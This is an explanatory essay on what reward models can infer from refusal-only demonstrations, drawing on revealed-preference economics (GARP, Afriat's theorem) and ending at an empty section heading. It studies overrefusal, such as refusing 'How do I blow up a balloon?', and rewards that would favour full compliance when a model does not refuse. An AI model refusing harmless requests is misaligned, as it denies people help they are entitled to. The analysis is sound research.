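# What a reward model can learn about values from demonstrations of refusal alone

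## What does it mean to learn values from demonstrations, and what is missing when every demonstration is a refusal?

Value learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from examples of their behavior, rather than writing the goal by hand. For a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the goal is usually a *reward function* r(x, y), which gives each response y to a prompt x a number, with higher numbers for better responses. Researchers train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to estimate this function from human data. Developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Here, "values" means only the ordering of responses that a reward function encodes.

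The idea of inferring preferences from behavior comes from economics. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper's purchases reveal what the shopper prefers, and Afriat's theorem later gave the conditions under which a finite list of purchases fits some stable preference. With language models, the observed choice is usually the response that a person (or a trusted model) wrote to a prompt, out of the many they could have written.

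### From examples to rewards

A *demonstration* is a prompt together with an expert's response to it. In the simplest method, *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model to give higher probability to the demonstrated responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the objective as minimizing the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. This trains the model to imitate the expert, but the objective contains no term for why the expert answered that way.

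*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. It usually assumes that the expert picks response y with probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is some default way of responding and β sets how loosely the expert follows the reward. The learner searches for the r that makes the observed responses most probable. Zeng and colleagues point out that this calculation requires the full *menu*, the set of options from which the expert chose. For free text the menu is every possible string, so practical algorithms use the model's own responses as the options the expert didn't choose.

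Demonstrations alone can yield a useful reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish 4,000 demonstrations from a model's own responses, then used its score as the reward. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and further training on the learned reward raised that to 85.8%. But half of the prompts came from a collection about helpfulness and half from one about harmlessness, so the demonstrations showed both how to help and when to hold back.

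The third method uses *pairwise comparisons*. A person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns these picks into scores by assuming that

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. These predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Zeng and colleagues therefore note that the data don't determine a unique reward function unless one first sets the score of some reference response. This particular ambiguity is harmless because it never changes which response is best.

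Supervised fine-tuning does not produce a reward model, but the same algebra lets us interpret its result in terms of reward. If we assume the fine-tuned model is the best policy for some reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, then the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt equals β, the penalty's weight, times the difference in how much training raised their log-probabilities. A model that became much more likely to refuse during training therefore behaves as if refusing had gained reward. Under this assumption, the refusals of ordinary fine-tuned models are also evidence about learned values.

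### What more data cannot fix

Suppose a host serves meat to the same guest at dinner every month, and the guest always declines it. After two dinners, the host may suspect that the guest just wasn't hungry on those nights. After a hundred, the host can be quite sure that this guest declines meat at this table. Learning this from repeated refusals is *estimation*, which improves with every dinner.

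After a hundred dinners, the host still doesn't know why the guest refuses the meat. The guest may be a vegetarian, may keep a religious diet that this kitchen does not meet, may dislike the host's cooking, or may never eat in company. A vegetarian would probably accept a plate of lentils and someone who never eats in company would not, but the host has never served lentils. The host would learn more from serving them once than from serving another hundred roasts. The host also doesn't know whether the guest would choose the chicken or the beef if they had to eat some meat. These are problems of *identification*, which concerns what could be learned from unlimited data of a given kind.

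In a passage quoted in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two problems by imagining that the researcher has infinitely many observations and asking what remains in doubt. Often the data only narrow the answer to a range or a set of possibilities, which econometricians call *partial identification*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticizes resolving this ambiguity by picking the simplest hypothesis that fits. Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The criticism is relevant to reward models because training returns one function even when many would fit the data.

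*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to rewards. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of that expert's demonstrations can distinguish them. Under the paper's test, this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, just as a host who will only serve meat doesn't need to know about lentils.

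### Four responses and two kinds of prompt

The running example includes harmful and harmless prompts, which can have very similar wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the pair "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" Each prompt has four possible responses.

- Refuse: decline in a sentence and stop.
- Comply: give the full answer, which for the house means usable instructions for an explosion.
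- Give a safe partial answer: for the house, say that demolition is a job for licensed contractors with a permit, and leave out the method.
- Lecture: explain at length why the request is dangerous or wrong, without helping.

The dataset is *refusal-only*, meaning that every prompt is harmful and every response is "refuse". Its *support* is the set of prompts and responses that occur in it, which excludes the balloon question and the other three responses to the house question.

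The example separates "refuse" from "lecture" more cleanly than real data does. Kim and Kim found that most responses in the safety dataset they used combine a stock refusal with an explanation, which puts them somewhere between the two. The example keeps refusing and lecturing apart because a reward function can score them differently.

It also assumes that the demonstrator could have given any of the four responses and judged refusal the best. That isn't true of a dataset that *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes, in which the answer to every harmful query is drawn at random from 20 fixed refusal templates. Reading those answers as "refusal beats a safe partial answer" assumes a comparison that nobody made. The example still assumes that the demonstrator compared all four responses, which gives the refusals the most informative reading they can have.

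### Two gaps

Even on that generous reading, the data lack two things. They contain no harmless prompts (the *coverage gap*), and they don't rank complying, partly answering and lecturing against one another (the *ranking gap*). Three invented reward functions show how much values can differ because of these gaps. Each row lists the responses from highest score to lowest.

| Reward function | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
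|---|---|---|
| Intended | refuse, partial, lecture, comply | comply, partial, lecture, refuse |
| Blanket refusal | refuse, partial, lecture, comply | refuse, partial, lecture, comply |
| Compliance second | refuse, comply, partial, lecture | comply, partial, lecture, refuse |

All three put "refuse" first on harmful prompts, so all three fit a refusal-only dataset of any size.

The coverage gap, which separates the first two rows, leaves room for *overrefusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, found that refusal-only training pushed five models toward refusing everything within a few dozen steps. Reward models can go wrong in a similar way. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained a reward model to score harmfulness, using conversations in which hired workers had tried to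 draw harmful answers out of a model and then graded the result from 0 to 4. The reward model often mistook helpfulness for harmfulness, which Bianchi and colleagues attributed to training data made up solely of such adversarial questions. Those grades hold much more information than refusals alone, but they still did not make up for the missing ordinary questions.

The ranking gap separates the first row from the third. Four responses make six pairs. Knowing that "refuse" is best settles the three pairs that include it and leaves the other three open, so all six orderings of the remaining responses fit the data. Their order matters only when the system does something other than refuse, which can happen because a user has disguised a harmful request, because the model samples its responses at random and sometimes draws an unlikely one, or because its developers have ruled out flat refusals.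 Under the choice formula above, the odds of complying against partly answering are the default odds multiplied by exp([r(x, comply) − r(x, partial)]/β). Refusals supply no information about that difference in reward. A model whose reward has the third row's ordering would tend toward the most dangerous response when it doesn't refuse.

Common sense does not easily fill this gap. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate five types of response that overlap closely with the four here. After full compliance, people liked partial answers best, and these cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But several widely used reward models often scored partial answers lowest among the responses other than full compliance. User opinion is also an unsafe guide, because participants preferred full compliance even when the study had assigned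 them a malicious motive.

Comparisons would supply the missing ranking, but they are hard to collect from a model that always refuses. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety training, built its pairs from the model's own responses. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them, leaving nothing to compare with its refusals. The team chose not to use harmful answers from another model.

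### Where such data come from

Safety fine-tuning commonly pairs harmful queries with refusals. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found no open dataset for this purpose, so they took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke bad behavior and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still used a similar mix, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

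Developers therefore seldom train only on refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as α times the loss on refusals plus (1 − α) times the loss on harmless queries with helpful answers. Refusal-only training is the case α = 1. It is still worth studying because refusals may be nearly all the evidence available near the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Ordinary instructions may lie far from that boundary. An example about how hurricanes form gives little guidance on whether to answer a question about blowing up balloons. Xue and colleagues identify this mismatch between general-purpose harmless data and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as a weakness of the standard mixture.

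OpenAI had traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). For GPT-5, it added a third option, much like the safe partial answer, and scored each response by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. This combined score ranks responses other than refusal, which is impossible with refusal-only data. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research toward explanations and safer alternatives.

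Zeng and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning handles unfamiliar situations better than imitation does, because it recovers the aim behind the demonstrations. That advantage depends on whether the demonstrations distinguish one aim from another. For a refusal-only dataset, we therefore need to ask which reward functions make refusal the best response in every example (the *consistent set*), which of these a trained model ends up following, and what further data would exclude the unintended ones.

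## What can a finite list of choices prove about preferences?

Economists first studied what choices reveal by looking at shoppers, because a shopper's options are easy to reconstruct. A shopper with a fixed sum to spend can buy any combination of goods that costs no more than that sum, so anyone who knows the prices and the purchase also knows everything the shopper turned down.

### From demand functions to shopping lists

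Samuelson wanted to free the theory of consumer behavior "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in economist Alan Isaac's 2008 lecture notes). A *utility function* scores bundles of goods the way a reward function scores responses. Nobody can observe utility, so in 1938 Samuelson proposed a rule about purchases, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, a shopper who buys bundle A when B is affordable must not buy B on another occasion when A is affordable.

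This rule compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss a longer contradiction, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. He proved that a shopper's demand obeys it exactly when some well-behaved preference would produce that demand. According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), Samuelson had thought the weak axiom sufficient, while Isaac writes that he had left the question open. By 1950 Samuelson accepted that it was almost sufficient but "not quite", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Samuelson's revealed preference failed* (2012).

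Houthakker's result was awkward for the original project because it showed that the axioms meant to replace utility had the same observable consequences as utility. According to the blog post, one critic, Wong, read this as a defeat, whereas Samuelson presented it as the completion of his program. The equivalence is useful to anyone trying to learn values from behavior because it gives the conditions under which a utility function can describe choices.

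*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) points out that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed the economist could see a shopper's entire demand function, meaning what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. Sydney Afriat asked what follows from a finite list of purchases, first in a discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), and then in a 1967 journal article. In 1982, Hal Varian made the result widely usable with a fast algorithm and gave Afriat's condition the name economists still use, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

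### Three shoppers

Suppose a shopper buys bundle x_t on day t at prices p_t. (Here x is a bundle of goods, not a prompt.) At those prices, any bundle y costs p_t·y, the sum of each quantity times its price. The purchase x_t is *revealed preferred* to y if y cost no more than x_t that day (p_t·y ≤ p_t·x_t), and *strictly* revealed preferred if y cost less.

If y cost less than x_t, choosing x_t shows a strict preference only if the money left over after buying y could have bought something better than y. Economists therefore assume *local non-satiation*, meaning that close to any bundle there is another that the shopper likes more. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any list of purchases.

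GARP forbids a chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

Three examples of shoppers show what the test can detect. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed. Each shopper spends exactly 5 a day. The bundle (3, 1) means three apples and one pear.

| Case | Monday's bundle | Tuesday's bundle | Tuesday's bundle at Monday's prices | Monday's bundle at Tuesday's prices |
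|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Empty pass | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 7 | 7 |
| Informative pass | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 |

In the violation, the shopper buys more pears when pears are expensive and more apples when apples are expensive. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost only 4. Monday's purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (1, 2) over (2, 1), and Tuesday's reveals the reverse.

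In the empty pass, neither bundle was affordable on the day the shopper bought the other. The list satisfies GARP only because the shopper never had a choice between the two bundles. In the informative pass, the shopper chose (3, 1) on Monday when (2, 1) was also affordable, and (3, 1) was too expensive on Tuesday, so the purchases show a consistent preference for (3, 1) over (2, 1).

Anyone who likes apples would prefer (3, 1) to (2, 1), whatever they bought. But we can also infer a less obvious preference from the same purchases. On Tuesday one apple and two pears would have cost 4, so this shopper prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2).

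### What Afriat proved

Any shopper who maximizes a locally non-satiated utility will satisfy GARP, since a cycle would require some bundle to be better than itself. Afriat's surprising result was the converse. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, four statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference fits the list.
2. The list satisfies GARP.
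3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each for every day, such that for every pair of days s and t,

   u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the list.

In the third statement's inequalities, u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on day t, and λ_t is the utility an extra unit of money would have brought that day. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is the extra money the shopper would have needed on day t to buy day s's bundle instead. The utility of day s's bundle can exceed u_t by at most λ_t times this amount. If that bundle would have cost less on day t than the one bought, its utility must be lower than u_t.

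Let Monday be day 1 and Tuesday day 2. For the violation, the inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂.

Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers must be positive. No utility function that satisfies the assumption can explain these purchases.

For the empty pass, they are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂.

If both λs equal 1, Monday's bundle can be anywhere from 2 points worse than Tuesday's to 2 points better. With large enough λs, the gap can be any size. Fostel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a utility function built from such data. They prove that when no purchased bundle was affordable on any other day, the inequalities have a solution for every possible ranking of the bundles.

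For the informative pass, they become

λ₁ ≤ u₁ − u₂ ≤ 2λ₂.

With both λs equal to 1, Monday's bundle is better by at least 1 point and at most 2. Every gap in that range fits the purchases equally well, so even here the theorem gives a set of utility functions rather than just one.

All three shoppers faced the same two budgets, so the shoppers who passed could have failed. But Isaac lists an objection by Robert Pollak that no shopper can fail the test when budgets don't overlap, for example because income grows much faster than prices change. We learn little from a pass that was guaranteed, which is a serious problem for a record made only of refusals.

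Failing GARP also needs interpreting, because the test gives only a yes or no, and real purchases often violate it. Afriat proposed a measure of how severe the violations are, which Dziewulski and colleagues call the critical cost-efficiency index. Suppose we count a bundle as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper in the violation scores 0.8, because on both days the rejected bundle cost 4 and the shopper spent 5. We could describe this person as a maximizer who tolerates wasting up to a fifth of the budget.

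### Why the absence of cycles is enough

The hard part of the theorem is showing that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. Fostel and colleagues give a short argument for lists without ties, in which no bundle costs exactly as much as the one the shopper bought instead.

If there are no cycles, there must be a day on which every other bundle on the list was too expensive. Otherwise, we could start on any day, find another bundle that would have cost less that day, move to the day it was bought, and repeat. Because the list is finite, we would eventually return to a day we had already visited, and the days in between would form a cycle that violates GARP.

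Call the day on which everything else was too expensive day n, and set it aside. Suppose we have already found numbers that satisfy the inequalities for the remaining days. We can now add day n in two steps:

- Choose u_n low enough that u_n ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_n − x_t) for every other day t.
- Choose λ_n high enough that u_s ≤ u_n + λ_n p_n·(x_s − x_n) for every other day s. This is always possible, because every other bundle cost more on day n, so each λ_n is multiplied by a positive number.

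A list with one purchase has an obvious solution, and repeating these steps extends it to a list of any length. The conclusion also holds when there are ties, but the argument is longer because raising λ_n has no effect when the extra cost is zero.

The numbers then give a utility for every possible bundle, including those the shopper never bought:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all days t, of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t).

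This function explains the purchases because, on each day t, the chosen bundle x_t has at least as much utility as any other bundle the shopper could afford. Any affordable bundle cost no more than x_t that day, so the formula for day t gives it a value of at most u_t. Its utility is the smallest value over all days, so it can't exceed u_t either. The inequalities ensure that x_t itself has utility exactly u_t.

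### What remains free

Some of the remaining freedom is only a matter of units. If U explains a list of purchases, so does any increasing transformation of it, such as 2U or exp(U), because it ranks all bundles in the same order. The size of a utility gap therefore has no meaning here. Gap sizes do have a meaning in the Bradley–Terry model, but only because the model uses them to predict how often one option is chosen over another. A list with one choice from each menu doesn't contain those frequencies.

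The size of the gap, which can be anywhere from 1 to 2 in the informative pass, affects how the constructed function ranks bundles that the shopper never bought. With both λs set to 1 and u₂ set to 0, consider four apples and a mixed bundle of two apples and one and a half pears. If the gap is 1, the formula gives the four apples a utility of 0 and the mixed bundle 0.5. If the gap is 2, the four apples get 1 and the mixed bundle still gets 0.5. Both functions explain both purchases, but given only these two options, a shopper maximizing the first would choose the mixed bundle and a shopper maximizing the second would choose the apples.

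We also can't tell from the list whether the shopper's utility is *concave*, which roughly means that each additional unit adds less than the one before. By Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated utility fits the choices, a concave one fits too, so finding a concave fit is no evidence that the shopper's own utility is concave. For example, a shopper might dislike mixtures and prefer either many apples or many pears. This shopper would skip the mixed bundles, but a concave function can still fit those choices by assigning the mixtures and the extremes equal utility.

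This limit applies to finite lists of purchases made under ordinary prices. Dziewulski and colleagues describe Philip Reny's result that an increasing utility function can still explain any infinite list that satisfies GARP, but that no concave one can explain some of these lists. Concavity can also become testable when the price of a good depends on how much the shopper buys. The preferences a dataset can rule out therefore depend on the menus as well as the number of observations.

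### From shoppers to radars

In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) used Afriat's theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning to study an enemy radar that adjusts its signals while tracking a drone. The drone's maneuvers serve as prices and the radar's settings as quantities. The budget was harder to find, and they derived one from a limit on how precisely the radar can track its target.

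Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is maximizing something, but their method first tests whether any utility function could explain the radar's behavior. Their method also differs in letting the observer choose the maneuvers, and so create the most informative menus. Measurement noise might cause an apparent violation, so the paper develops a statistical test that allows for it.

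In a later monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), the goal is explicitly a set of utility functions. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate isn't useful, since any increasing transformation of it would fit just as well. Analysts who want one function can take a point near the middle of the set of solutions to Afriat's inequalities. The monograph lists several definitions of "middle", but the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

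A set can still give useful predictions. Krishnamurthy's rule is to predict every new choice that would keep the list free of violations. Suppose that on Wednesday apples and pears both cost 1, and the shopper from the informative pass has 4 to spend. Without the earlier purchases, we could only predict that the shopper will buy between zero and four apples.

The two purchases narrow this to more than one apple and at most three. Buying one apple or fewer would mean choosing a bundle that was affordable on Tuesday, when the shopper preferred (2, 1), even though (2, 1) now costs only 3. Buying more than three would mean choosing a bundle that was cheaper than (3, 1) on Monday, even though (3, 1) is affordable again. Any amount in that range is consistent with the record.

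The predictions assume that the agent isn't trying to mislead the observer. The monograph also shows how the radar could give up a little performance to make its utility harder to infer.

### Menus without prices

Responses to a prompt have no prices, so Afriat's inequalities don't apply to them directly. But Marcel Richter showed in 1966 that the idea of a forbidden cycle works for menus of any kind, a result that Dziewulski and colleagues restate. Option a is revealed preferred to b if the person chose a from a menu that contained b, and strictly preferred if b was not also acceptable. Some preference explains exactly which options the person found acceptable on every menu if and only if no cycle of these revealed preferences contains a strict one. Richter called this condition the *congruence axiom*.

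When each menu has one acceptable choice and there are finitely many options, the matching utilities are easy to construct. Each observation requires

u(chosen option) > u(every other option on that menu).

If there are no cycles, at least one option was never rejected. We give one such option the highest number, remove it, and repeat with the rest. We don't need λ because these choices don't involve money. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a version of Afriat's theorem for shoppers that also omits λ and uses only the order of the utilities.

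Suppose a demonstrator answering the question about blowing up a balloon chooses complying over a partial answer, a partial answer over a lecture, and a lecture over complying, each time from a menu of two. No two of these choices contradict each other, but together they form a cycle. If the demonstrator also chooses from a menu of all three, they will pick a response they earlier rejected for one of the others, so the new choice will contradict an earlier one. Isaac explains that this is why Kenneth Arrow could show that the weak axiom is sufficient when it applies to every finite menu, and Amartya Sen later showed that menus of two and three options are enough. Few real datasets contain all of those menus, so we still have to check for longer cycles.

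Without prices, we also lose the assumption that more is better, which let us infer preferences about many other bundles from one purchase. Dziewulski and colleagues replace it with a ranking, supplied by the analyst, that every acceptable utility function must respect. We might assume, for instance, that adding a safety warning to a dangerous answer never makes it worse. If a demonstrator refuses when the alternative is the answer with a warning, we can then also infer that refusing is at least as good as the answer without one. This second comparison comes partly from our assumption, and would be wrong if the assumption were.

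Shoppers' choices can contradict each other when a change in prices makes a bundle they once bought affordable again on a day when they buy something else. Similarly, choices from menus of responses can contradict each other only if the demonstrator chose some response from one menu and passed it over on another.

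## Why does a record made only of refusals pass every consistency test?

In the running example, refusing the question about blowing up a house reveals a preference for refusing over each of the other three responses. Each further refusal of a harmful prompt reveals the same three preferences.

A record fails a consistency test when the preferences it reveals form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The demonstrator always refused, so every preference in this record puts "refuse" above another option. A cycle would also need a preference that puts another option above "refuse", and the record contains none. It therefore satisfies Richter's congruence axiom, the counterpart of GARP for menus without prices. A script that printed the same refusal whatever the prompt would also pass. To know whether passing is evidence of anything, we need to know how easily the record could have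 failed.

### How often do random choices pass?

The *power* of a consistency test is the chance that it rejects choices that were not made by maximizing any stable preference. There are countless ways to choose without a stable preference, so we need a benchmark. In 1962 Gary Becker considered shoppers who pick at random from the bundles that use up their budget. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used this idea to measure power. The analyst generates many random datasets from the budgets the real shopper faced, and the test's power is the share of them that violate the axiom.

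In the shopping example, an apple cost 1 and a pear 2 on Monday, the prices were reversed on Tuesday, and each shopper spent 5 a day. If a shopper chose at random, Monday's bundle would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday only if it contained more than one and two-thirds pears. The shopper can buy at most two and a half pears, so this happens a third of the time. The same is true of Tuesday's bundle at Monday's prices. A violation requires both, which has a probability of 1/9, so the random shopper would pass eight times out of nine.

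The test usually gets weaker as the number of goods grows. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behavior that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. Any cycle includes a bundle that the shopper could have afforded on another day when prices were higher on average, so the bundle must consist mostly of goods that were cheap that day. Random spending on many goods rarely has this pattern, just as a long series of coin flips rarely comes up mostly heads.

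In simulations based on the spread of prices in American grocery data, over 90% of random shoppers passed with ten purchases and nine goods. Adding purchases lowered the pass rate only slowly. With fifty purchases and twenty goods, 95% still passed.

### One ranking or many

To calculate the power of the test for refusals, we have to decide how the demonstrator's preferences on one prompt relate to those on another. We assume strict preferences in each case below, since indifference could again explain any record.

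Suppose a single ranking of the four responses applies to every prompt. A record then passes only if the demonstrator gives the same response each time. If the choices are random, the first can be anything and each later one matches it with probability 1/4, so a record of k prompts passes with probability

(1/4)^(k−1) = 4^(1−k).

The probability of passing this test by chance on five prompts is 1/256, so the test is demanding, and five refusals pass it. The ranking that explains those refusals also applies to the question about blowing up a balloon, so refusing must be the best response there too. A sensible demonstrator who refuses the question about the house and answers the one about the balloon would fail the test.

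If each prompt has its own ranking, a record with one choice per prompt will always pass, because some ranking puts each chosen response first. Even randomly chosen responses would pass, so the test has no power. Adding prompts wouldn't help, because each would have its own ranking too. Repeating a prompt would give the test some power, since two random answers agree only a quarter of the time, but it would only check whether the demonstrator answers that prompt consistently.

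A compromise is to assume one ranking for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones.

| Assumption | Share of random records on five harmful prompts that pass | What five refusals imply about the balloon question |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking for every prompt | 1/256 | Refusing is best |
| A separate ranking for each prompt | All | Nothing |
| One ranking for harmful prompts, another for harmless ones | 1/256 | Nothing |

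The test depends on the assumption that prompts share a ranking, which also extends refusal to every prompt in the group. If some of those prompts are harmless, the result is overrefusal. The compromise avoids this only because the analyst has already sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless, which is the distinction the reward model was supposed to learn.

Economists face a similar trade-off. They can make a test with many goods stricter by assuming that the goods fall into groups and that the shopper has a separate sub-utility for each group. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random shoppers passed without this assumption. With three groups of eight goods, at most 73% passed, and with six groups of four, at most 7%. Passing the stricter test is evidence for a stable preference and the assumed grouping together, so a consistent shopper could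 fail because the grouping is wrong.

A standard way to correct for loose assumptions is to use Reinhard Selten's score, which takes a model's success rate and subtracts the share of all possible behavior that the model allows. Ellis and Freeman (2020) used this score in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, which tested whether people weigh related decisions together or one at a time. More subjects passed the test of an intermediate model than passed the test of either of the other two models, but the intermediate model also permitted more kinds of behavior. On Selten's score, the intermediate model best described only 5% of subjects, while 73% appeared to consider each decision separately.

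The assumption of separate rankings fits the five refusals, but it would also fit any other record, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. The other two assumptions each score 255/256. The correction rightly discards the empty assumption, but it doesn't show whether refusing the balloon question is best or unknown.

### Counting the rankings that survive

The refusals still show which response ranked first on each covered prompt, even though the consistency test has no power.

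Suppose the data include two harmful prompts but not the balloon question, and each of the three prompts has its own ranking of four responses. There are 24 possible rankings for each prompt, so there are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 combinations. Only 6 of the 24 rankings put "refuse" first, so the two refusals leave 6 × 6 × 24 = 864 combinations and rule out the other fifteen-sixteenths.

All of that progress concerns the two covered prompts. Each of the four responses to the balloon question, including refusal, is best in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 864 surviving combinations. That is a quarter of them, the same share as before we saw any data.

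Counting combinations gives a probability only if we add a *prior*, a judgment about how likely each combination was before we saw the data. The count alone therefore doesn't show that there is a 25% chance that refusing is best. That figure assumes that all the combinations were equally likely, which means that preferences on one prompt tell us nothing about preferences on another.

Someone else might think it just as likely that a single ranking applies to all prompts as that each prompt has its own. Under a single ranking, the chance that refusing is best on both harmful prompts is 1/4, while under separate rankings it is 1/16. After two refusals, this person should therefore put a probability of 4/5 on the single ranking. The chance that refusing is best for the balloon question becomes

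4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/4 = 85%.

The record and the 864 surviving combinations are unchanged. The answer rises from 25% to 85% because this prior puts most of the weight on the 6 combinations in which all three prompts have the same ranking, and the refusals give no basis for choosing which prior to use.

### When is passing informative?

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) compares a shopper who passes a consistency test after ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. Gauthier and colleagues argue that passing is informative only if the data were rich enough to reveal an inconsistency large enough to matter, and they calculate how much data that takes.

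The method assumes that the budgets are a random sample from some distribution and that similar budgets lead to similar choices, with a known limit on how quickly choices can change as budgets change. Given enough purchases, any rule that fits them must then be close to the shopper's true rule, even for budgets outside the sample. If the true rule is far from every utility-maximizing rule, none of those rules can fit the purchases, and the shopper fails the test.

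For any distance ε and any small probability δ, there is a sample size at which the test detects every shopper more than ε away from utility maximization with probability at least 1 − δ. Conversely, we can ask how large a departure a given sample could have detected. Gauthier and colleagues present these as results about what is possible, since an analyst often won't know how quickly choices can change.

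They also simulated shoppers with four goods who deviated from utility maximization by varying amounts. The basic test of utility maximization needed large samples to catch small deviations 90% of the time. A test of expected utility, which places stricter conditions on choices, needed only modest samples. This fits the pattern in the table above, where stronger assumptions make the test easier to fail.

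These guarantees don't carry over to refusals. The distance between two rules is an average over the same distribution that produced the sample. If that distribution contains only harmful prompts, the distance between a rule that refuses the balloon question and one that answers it can be zero, however large the sample is.

The assumption that similar prompts have similar best responses is also a problem. The questions about the house and the balloon differ by one word, yet their best responses are opposites. The assumption could hold only if we measured similarity by how harmful the requests are, which would require already knowing which requests are harmful.

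### Options the demonstrator never considered

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator compared all four responses. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that the standard revealed-preference argument relies on this kind of assumption, although research in marketing and psychology shows that shoppers don't consider every brand on the market. If the demonstrator never thought of saying that demolition is a job for licensed contractors, we can't infer from the refusal how they would rank that answer.

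If we know only that the demonstrator considered refusing and complying, each refusal leaves 12 of the 24 rankings possible instead of 6, and 4 of those 12 put the safe partial answer above refusing. With two harmful prompts and the balloon question, 3,456 combinations remain possible instead of 864. If we don't know what the demonstrator considered, all 13,824 remain possible, including those that put refusing last everywhere, because a person who thinks only of refusing will refuse whatever their preferences are.

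This is a realistic worry for written responses. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which people looked at more items when there were more to choose from, but were less likely to look at any particular one. A writer choosing among all possible strings of text can consider only a tiny fraction of them.

Cattaneo and colleagues show that we can still learn about preferences if the menu changes. They assume that removing options never makes a person less likely to consider the ones that remain. Suppose a demonstrator refuses 90% of the time when all four responses are available, but only 60% of the time when choosing between refusing and a safe partial answer. The demonstrator must have considered refusing at least 90% of the time with the full menu, and therefore at least 90% of the time with the short one. So with the short menu, the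 demonstrator considered refusing but chose the partial answer at least 30% of the time. If the demonstrator's preferences are stable, the partial answer must rank above refusing.

This approach can work well with real people. Cattaneo and colleagues applied an extended version of their model to an experiment in which participants chose a way to travel from many different menus. The recovered preferences closely matched the rankings the participants had reported separately.

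But the inference depends on how often the demonstrator's choice changes with the menu. If the demonstrator refuses every time from both menus, we still can't tell whether they preferred refusing to the partial answer or never thought of the partial answer.

### What consistency tests find in language models

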